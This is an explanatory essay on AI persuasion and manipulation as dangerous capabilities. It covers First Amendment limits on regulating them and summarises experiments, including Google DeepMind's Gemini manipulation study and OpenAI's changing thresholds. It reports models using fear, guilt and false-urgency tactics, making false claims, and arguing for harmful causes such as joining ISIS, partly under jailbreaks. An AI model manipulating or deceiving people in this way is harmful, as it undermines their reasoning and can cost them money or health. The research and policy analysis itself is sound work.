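# AI Persuasion and Manipulation as Harmful Capabilities Exercised Through Speech

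## Capability thresholds, persuasion and the First Amendment

AI persuasion is the use of an AI model's writing or conversation to change what a person believes or does. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, measure it. Some list its harmful forms among the abilities that could make a model dangerous, alongside help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Rules for dangerous abilities commonly set a threshold of ability and attach duties to it. In the United States, this method is difficult to apply to persuasion because a model persuades by communicating, and the First Amendment limits how the government may regulate communication.

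### Thresholds and what follows from crossing them

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. When a law sets the level, it is usually called a trigger. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-backed review of the research, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks, which commonly include thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "if-then commitment" and gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, then its developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

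Developers may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. In the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers first ask whether the model could enable extreme harm if deployed without further safeguards. They then ask whether the safeguards they have added make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" before each critical level so that testers notice when a model is approaching it. If a model reaches the critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a general release. Some companies commit to more. In the versions of their frameworks compared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta would withhold a model at its "High" level and stop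 development at "Critical", and OpenAI would halt development at "Critical" until its safeguards met a set standard.

Governments have so far mainly required documentation and reporting. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger proposals in Congress that would set up a federal testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

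Whether the First Amendment applies to a capability threshold depends on who sets it. The amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts also apply it to the states and public agencies, but it does not bind private companies. Google may hold back a persuasive model, or train it never to argue about elections, for any reason. If California wrote the same threshold into a statute, Google could ask a court to strike it down, because companies also have speech rights. Lawfare, an online law journal, has pointed out that even the state transparency laws, which require companies to publish information, can be challenged this way.

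### Informing and doing

Drafters who want a trigger to survive in court favour a distinction between informational and functional capabilities. An informational capability gives people knowledge or ideas that they then decide how to use. A functional capability brings about an effect directly, as code does when it runs, with no person's decision in between. Aiming a rule at functional capabilities makes it look like product safety regulation rather than censorship of what a model tells people. The distinction comes from disputes over software, above all *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, report that courts since the 1990s have adjusted the protection of code according to how functional it is.

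The best-known use of the argument in AI policy was a defense of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous abilities, such as enabling biological weapons capable of mass casualties, or to take precautions against the use of those abilities. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued that the bill restricted a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its output) for what they do, not for what they express. They compared it to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

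In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) answered that a language model's weights encode human speech that people selected and arranged with editorial judgment, so a law on creating or distributing those weights is a law on speech. But Paradis accepted that lawmakers could target hazardous uses more narrowly, so the two sides are closer on dangerous applications than on models themselves. This distinction can be tested against the three applications that Google tracks for misuse.

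| Capability | What the model produces | What comes between output and harm | Google's critical level, in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a cyberattack | Code and commands that act on a machine | Very little: the machine executes them | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Explaining how to make a weapon | Instructions for a willing reader | The reader must find materials, build the weapon and use it | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale |
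| Talking a person into a harmful act | Conversation with that person | The listener's own decision | Power to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |

Cyberattacks are the easy case because code acts on a server without having to persuade anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. Even so, cyberattacks are not entirely separate from persuasion, since many intrusions begin with an email that fools an employee.

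Weapon instructions are hard to classify under the First Amendment. They are information, and AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* notes that courts have recognised recipes and instruction manuals as protected speech. Yet appeals courts have given the government considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for making illegal drugs, evading taxes or committing murder for hire, as Paradis recounts. These courts treat the instructions as closer to a tool than to an opinion. The state worries that a reader who already wants to do harm will follow accurate directions, which requires no persuasion.

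Persuasion offers no such tool. If a chatbot talks a man into refusing treatment for a curable cancer, it has run no code and supplied no recipe, so there is nothing to regulate except its words. Those words caused the harm, but only because the man decided to act on them, and the definition of a functional capability excludes that kind of decision. Google's levels reflect the difference, measuring help to an attacker for cyberattacks and weapons but the effect on an audience for manipulation.

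A drafter might reply that some persuasion leaves the listener no real choice. This reply works only if the drafter can distinguish such persuasion from influence that leaves the listener free to decide.

### Four versions of one conversation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Suppose a recently widowed woman asks a chatbot whether to move her savings into a particular investment fund, and the company that runs the chatbot earns a commission if she does. The chatbot warmly tells her that it is a fine fund and that she should go ahead. This counts as persuasion under the paper's definition, even though it is hardly an argument.

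In a second version, the chatbot sets out the fund's fees, its returns over ten years and the chance of losing money, mentions the commission, and explains why it still recommends the fund. This is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny.

Now suppose the chatbot returns several times to a fear she mentioned earlier, that she will become a burden on her daughter. It reminds her that the offer closes at midnight, which is true, and suggests that talking it over with the family would only upset everyone. It never mentions the commission. Every statement is accurate, or at least arguable. This is manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation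 is often covert, by hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

In the last version, the chatbot follows its operator's instructions and falsely tells her that a federal guarantee covers the fund. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion and nudging separately, because coercion forcibly removes options and nudging changes how options appear.

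She could lose her money in any of the four, including the second, since honest advice sometimes turns out badly. She could also make money in the fourth. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate the harm of the process, which they find in every manipulation, from the harm of the outcome, which may not follow. This gives testers two things to measure, either of which could be the basis for a threshold: how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much it changes people's beliefs or actions (its efficacy).

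The second conversation is harder to distinguish from the third than the example suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Charity appeals and campaign speeches routinely play on fear and pity, and most people would be reluctant to call all of them manipulation. A scientist can use a rough boundary in an experiment, but a statute that punishes people for crossing the boundary needs to define it more precisely.

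### How courts test laws on speech

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Salib argues that it is not, while others base protection on the rights of the people who read it. If the First Amendment does apply, whether a law survives depends mostly on how it defines what it restricts. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. A viewpoint-based law goes further and favours one opinion on the subject over another. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) gives examples of both for AI. A statute forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy would be content-based. One forbidding it to say anything negative about the president, while allowing praise, would be viewpoint-based and almost certainly struck down. A privacy rule for every language model would be content-neutral. By the same reasoning, a ban on chatbots trying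 to change anyone's mind about vaccines would be content-based, and a ban on their arguing *against* vaccines would be viewpoint-based.

Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and usually cannot. Intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, covers many laws that burden speech without regard to its message. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 relies on a version of this test under which a law passes if it furthers an important or substantial government interest that is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression" and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. The law need not be the least restrictive option.

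A persuasion trigger has trouble meeting the middle condition because the state's interest in stopping a persuasive model, unlike its interest in stopping a cyberattack, concerns what listeners will come to believe. Greater persuasive force does not weaken the claim to protection either. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most AI speech rules, argues that "[w]e protect speech precisely because it is powerful."

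A drafter could argue that a ban on manipulation is content-neutral because manipulation is a process, but the argument is weaker than it is for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings. Sunstein would treat a deepfake ban as content-neutral because it depends on how someone produced the item, not on its message, though he concedes that the point is not entirely straightforward. An official can establish how someone made a video without considering what it says, but to find manipulation in the third conversation about the fund, an official would have to read it and judge how it was influencing the woman.

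Some speech falls outside these tests because it belongs to an unprotected category, a historically recognised kind of speech that the state may punish for its content. These categories include fraud, true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action, obscenity, child pornography and defamation within constitutional limits. Sunstein also counts bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation, false commercial advertising and copyright infringement as unprotected. Under a related rule, the state may restrict speech integral to unlawful conduct, meaning speech closely tied to a separate unlawful act. Sunstein argues that the same rules apply when a machine produces the words, and Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, agrees that the law can still reach chatbot output of these kinds. The mental state requirement, which sets what a speaker must know, intend or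 consciously risk before the law may punish the speech, is harder to apply to a chatbot. A court may have to look for that mental state in the company behind the chatbot or in the user who passes its words on.

Neither persuasion nor manipulation is on the list. Of the four conversations about the fund, only the last comes close to a listed category, because knowingly lying to get someone's money is the core of fraud. The third fits none of the categories. It isn't speech integral to a separate crime, because moving one's savings is legal.

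Timing adds to the problem. A court applying one of these categories decides whether particular words fall within it. A trigger that blocks a model's release takes effect before the model has produced any speech for the public, and it stops honest conversations along with manipulative ones. It is therefore a preventive rule, which restricts a broad class of speech in advance in order to stop the harmful part. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for dangerous models if it came with procedural safeguards. But they were considering catastrophic misuse and systems that escape human control, where the government can point to a harm beyond a change in what people think. To regulate persuasion, the government would have to convince a court that a model's power over its listeners is itself a kind of conduct, or else tie the trigger to speech that the law already allows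 it to punish. The remaining question is whether the case law permits either approach, and how much of the danger the resulting rule could still cover.

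## Google DeepMind's manipulation study and other persuasion experiments

A threshold for persuasion needs something testers can measure before a model's release. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to supply this for manipulation by running nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in all.

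Each participant began by rating a belief or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards, which were static cards with short arguments on them, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers chose cards that favoured one option and told Gemini to favour one too. For half of the chatting group, they used "explicit steering", instructing Gemini to pursue a hidden goal with particular manipulative techniques. For the other half, they used "non-explicit steering", giving Gemini the hidden goal but no list of techniques, and instructing it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

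Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaigning charity. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real $1 on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that did not, and could consult an adviser or spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

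The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if a participant who started on that side or neutral moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

### Results by subject

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 20 per cent of people who read flip cards sign a petition and 30 per cent of people who talk to a chatbot do, the odds of signing are 0.25 (20 to 80) for the card readers and about 0.43 (30 to 70) for the chatbot users. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The chatbot users are 50 per cent more likely to sign, an increase of ten people in every hundred, so reading the ratio as a 70 per cent increase in likelihood would overstate the effect.

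Each cell in the table below gives two odds ratios relative to flip cards, the first under explicit steering and the second under non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a ratio whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain its difference from 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
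| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Committed money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

Gemini did best in finance. Under explicit steering, it changed the fund preference of 65 per cent of the people who had started on the other side, compared with 35 per cent for the cards. It also led 62 per cent of participants to stake money on their choice, compared with 52 per cent for the cards. It did worst in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did.

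These ratios depend heavily on the cards. Explicitly steered Gemini strengthened the preferences of 59 per cent of eligible participants in health and 49 per cent in finance, while the cards did so for 58 per cent in health and 17 per cent in finance. The health ratio is therefore close to 1, even though Gemini strengthened the preferences of a larger share of participants in health than in finance. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have been unusually convincing, and participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. A regulator who sets a threshold at "twice as persuasive as ordinary material" would have to specify the material, because rewriting it could change whether a model crosses the threshold.

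### Technique and success

The odds ratios measure efficacy. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model count eight kinds of manipulative cues in Gemini's replies, but only in the policy conversations. The cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the listener, casting doubt on the listener's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

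At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. So Gemini sometimes used these techniques when it was given a goal but not told to use them, even though it was instructed not to deceive. Several of the cues, such as guilt and pressure to conform, don't require a false statement. In separate simulated conversations, where Gemini's task was only to help a user decide, the rate was 1.9 per cent.

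Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the researchers found no significant difference between explicit and non-explicit steering on any of the four policy outcomes. For example, about 40 per cent of participants signed the petition under explicit steering, compared with 39 per cent under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering was more effective on some belief measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count manipulative cues in those domains.

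The results also varied by cue. Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The study did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the cause could run the other way, for example if Gemini turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

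Regulators should count manipulative techniques if they are worried about the process of manipulation, and measure success at persuasion if they are worried about the outcome, which is closer to the European Union's test of "significant harm". But a measure of success includes people who were convinced by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy. Their study had no group in which Gemini argued only from evidence, so readers cannot tell how much of the measured success came from honest argument.

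Counting manipulative techniques is difficult because people disagree about what qualifies. The automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of borderline replies. In a small sample of those borderline replies, experts agreed with the automated judge only slightly more often than chance, and with lay reviewers even less. Such disagreement is likely because the definitions require fear to be "excessive" and blame to be laid "unfairly". A company facing a penalty would dispute these borderline cases.

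Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured a different propensity, whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful at all. They wrote 600 statements in six categories, including harmless facts, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts. They asked one model to persuade another, which played a sceptical human, of each statement, and a third model judged whether the persuader tried. Many leading models tried even on topics such as incitement and radicalisation, where they refuse direct requests for help. When prompted, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS to a simulated user who had just condemned it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, made such attempts more common.

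Kowal and colleagues used simulated listeners, so they could test topics that no ethics board would allow with real people, but their results don't show whether the arguments would have convinced anyone. Their test would also be awkward to turn into law. It identifies harm by the conclusion a model argues for, so a statute based on it would have to list forbidden conclusions, which would make it plainly content-based.

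### Facts as the main lever

In experiments on political chatbots, the methods that persuade people are fairly consistent and have little to do with emotional pressure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical condition moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

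The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener. Personal information added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5 points that separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different final training. Of eight persuasion strategies, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

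Lin and colleagues (2025) found much the same for candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) recount in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertising tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where loyalties were presumably weaker. Supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success of the 27 rhetorical strategies the team coded.

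Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that models made in their 2025 experiments and rated 81 per cent as accurate. Instructing models to supply facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the Lin experiments, chatbots were told to stay factual, but those promoting right-leaning candidates made noticeably more false claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

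The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models appear to make more errors because they make more claims, and making more claims is what makes them more persuasive. A rule against false statements would therefore prevent some real harm but leave most of the models' persuasive power intact.

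It also complicates the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, which assumes that a listener can examine the evidence. In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found about 37 checkable claims in a typical AI conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hardly anyone can examine claims at that rate. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A listener who cannot keep up is not reasoning freely in any strong sense, but none of the eight cues on Google DeepMind's list would detect this.

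### Chatbots against paid persuaders

Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) reported that a language model could out-persuade crowd workers paid to persuade, and they attributed part of its advantage to emphatic wording. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much more skilled persuaders. Each participant discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. Compared with a neutral chat, crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, the best tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models were more persuasive than every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points.

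The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. They then had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that replayed their conversations and showed what the AI would have written at each point. Afterwards they scored 9.7, still about four points behind the AI.

The AI tied with the coached debaters only when it was limited to a human's message length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the AI's claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Emphatic wording, the explanation from the earlier work, did not account for the difference here. The result suggests that regulators could limit the length or speed of messages, an option that discussions of thresholds usually leave out. Such a limit would apply to any subject, so officials would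 not have to judge how an argument worked on someone, but it would also make chatbots worse at other tasks.

Several models that were already widely available when researchers tested them have now surpassed expert humans at persuasion in text. That level seems like a natural place to set a threshold, but its consequences, whatever they are, have not been obvious enough for developers to withdraw the models.

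### Beliefs and actions

Anyone setting a threshold also has to decide whether to measure what people think or what they do. The choice matters because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the two don't move together. Its chatbots tried to get British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

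The first of these experiments compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. A combination's effect on support for a petition was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the least effective of eight at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The most effective, with a gain of 23.7 points, let the model mix emotional appeals, anticipated regret, small escalating commitments and other methods. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

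Akbulut and colleagues found a similar split between countries. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen a belief, but more likely to commit themselves or their money.

A test of beliefs alone would therefore miss a model that argues poorly but is very good at getting sympathisers to act. Such a model would be useful both to a charity and to someone organising a riot. The behaviour measured in the experiment was the listener signing a petition, a right that the First Amendment explicitly mentions. Although conduct is easier to regulate than opinion, an American rule that took effect when a model produced too many signatures would treat the exercise of that right as the harm.

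### Averages, worst cases and scale

Most of these results are averages, which can hide large differences between people. A mean shift of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. The second case is much more alarming if the subject is medical treatment or someone's savings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that a manipulative chatbot moved participants by 15.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Some of that spread is noise in how people fill in a scale, but an experiment with one conversation per person cannot show how much.

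The worst case can mean the most dangerous version of the model or the most susceptible listener. On the model side, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with the average of 9.4, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of that configuration's claims were false. They also took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A developer who tests a model as sold, with ordinary instructions, is not measuring how persuasive a determined user could make it.

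Susceptible listeners are harder to study. The participants were adults who had signed up for online surveys, and survey panels probably underrepresent people who are recently bereaved or in the middle of a psychotic episode. Akbulut and colleagues list the exploitation of vulnerable people as something still to be tested.

A small effect can still change many votes if a chatbot talks with enough people. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks with five million voters and changes one vote in every 200. That effect is half a percentage point, less than most of the effects above, but it changes 25,000 votes. If each of those voters switches from one main candidate to the other, the margin moves by 50,000. In a close race, an effect this small would be hard to detect, because a simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 150,000 people in each. This example is only an illustration, since the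 2 to 3 points in the Lin experiments measure how warmly people rated a candidate and do not translate directly into votes.

Donations give a firmer basis for estimating effects at scale because they can be added up across conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more than the neutral chat, which would come to £213,000 across one million conversations. Fundraisers would need about 167,000 hours to hold a million ten-minute conversations, at a cost of about £23 million at the experiment's rate of pay. The model's better technique accounts for a threefold difference in the money raised per person, but its main advantage is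 that it can hold all those conversations at once.

Several factors could make AI persuasion weaker in practice. When the same team followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect, but the effect on donations had disappeared. Voters also hear from the other side and can end the conversation. Participants in the Lin experiments were paid to take part and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

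Warnings can help, depending on what they reveal. Labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect in the studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. But in the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation cut the shift from 15.3 points to 3.3. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people primed to see a chatbot as politically slanted were less likely to call it persuasive.

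All this makes scale hard to write into a capability threshold. The effect of one conversation depends mostly on the model, but the number of conversations depends on who is using it, their budget and the platforms they use, and that number can change a thousandfold after release without any change to the model. A rule on mass persuasion might work better if it focused on the operator of a campaign rather than the developer of the model, though an operator's political speech is also strongly protected.

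### The limits of small stakes

Participants in the Google DeepMind experiments could lose at most a few dollars of bonus, and in the Save the Children experiment at most £1. Google's critical level for manipulation, however, concerns high-stakes settings and severe harm, and it is not clear that results with small stakes predict results with large ones. People may give up a pound easily but grow careful when a chatbot asks for their savings. Akbulut and colleagues found roughly this pattern, at very small stakes, in the policy experiments. About 40 per cent of the people who talked to explicitly steered Gemini signed a free petition, but only 15 per cent gave up any money, which was not reliably more than the 12 per cent among people who read cards.

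The experiments could also underestimate how much chatbots can influence people. Participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once, for a few minutes. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every night for months may come to trust it in a way they wouldn't after one session. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as an open question for the same reason. None of these experiments tested companionship, romance or mental health.

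Researchers can lengthen the conversations and raise the bonuses, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm just to test whether a model can. Direct evidence about lost savings or refused treatment will have to come from people who used a chatbot after its release, which is too late for a threshold meant to prevent the release to protect them.

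## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for manipulation

AI companies have had to set their thresholds for persuasion without direct evidence from high-stakes conversations. OpenAI published a threshold in December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. In May 2026 it put manipulation back on a list of risks, but without a threshold. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its own.

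### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Strong persuasion was usually rare because it took a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasive content within its ability at almost no cost, so OpenAI defined each risk level by the human persuasion that a model could match.

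| Level | Persuasive effect | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as a reputable newspaper's op-ed or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | Campaigns, biased journalists and ordinary scammers would gain a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
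| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | The model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to keep developing it only if it scored high or below. Its testers would examine versions trained specifically for misuse. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative.

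Researchers can test the lower half of this scale by having one group read an op-ed and another talk to a chatbot. The models that out-persuaded champion debaters in the 2026 British experiments would probably be well past medium. The upper half is much harder to test. OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent, but such a person presumably relies on reputation, organisation and years of work as well as on words, and an experiment with short conversations cannot reproduce those. Testers could therefore show that a model had passed medium, but not whether it had reached high, the level at which OpenAI had promised not to release it.

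The first three levels also don't depend on whether the model is honest, so a model that wrote scrupulously fair op-eds could score medium. Only the critical level, which refers to people acting against their own interest, comes close to describing manipulation.

### The removal of persuasion in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

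- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- It is net new, so nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
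- It is instantaneous or irremediable, because people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure can repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and referred to its definition of severe harm, but it did not discuss each criterion. Severity is the most obvious obstacle, because a manipulated election could do great damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a loss that economists could price. Persuasion also fits poorly with the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since people can change their minds again, although they cannot take back a vote. Experiments can measure how far a chatbot moves opinion, but not how likely that movement is to lead to thousands of deaths. Persuasion fits the "net new" criterion better, because no campaign in 2021 could hold a million individual conversations at once for just the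 cost of computing.

OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The 2023 framework had put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In the 2025 version, both appear within research categories, social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under the undermining of safeguards. In both places the concern is a model that deceives people as a step towards something else, such as a cyberattack or escaping oversight.

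OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to three other parts of the company's work: the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave; its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also cites the company's support for technical standards and state bills on provenance, which help people find out where content came from. Provenance is useful against fabricated recordings but probably does less against persuasion, since labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in the studies described earlier.

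Experts disagreed about the change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to it. But an AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service, and said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons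 or cyberattacks.

Zvi Mowshowitz's objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* was more specific. He accepted that society and other OpenAI teams should deal with persuasion at the medium level. But he argued that society could not cope with a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He added that a preparedness framework exists to track such risks long before they arrive.

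This is a good answer on severity, since a model that could persuade almost anyone to do anything could presumably persuade an official to hand over the means to kill thousands of people. The answer is weaker on measurement, because tracking a risk requires some sign that a model is approaching the critical level, and nobody has a safe way to test for that level.

### The European code and OpenAI's new framework

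European regulation brought the category back. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional instead of mandatory.

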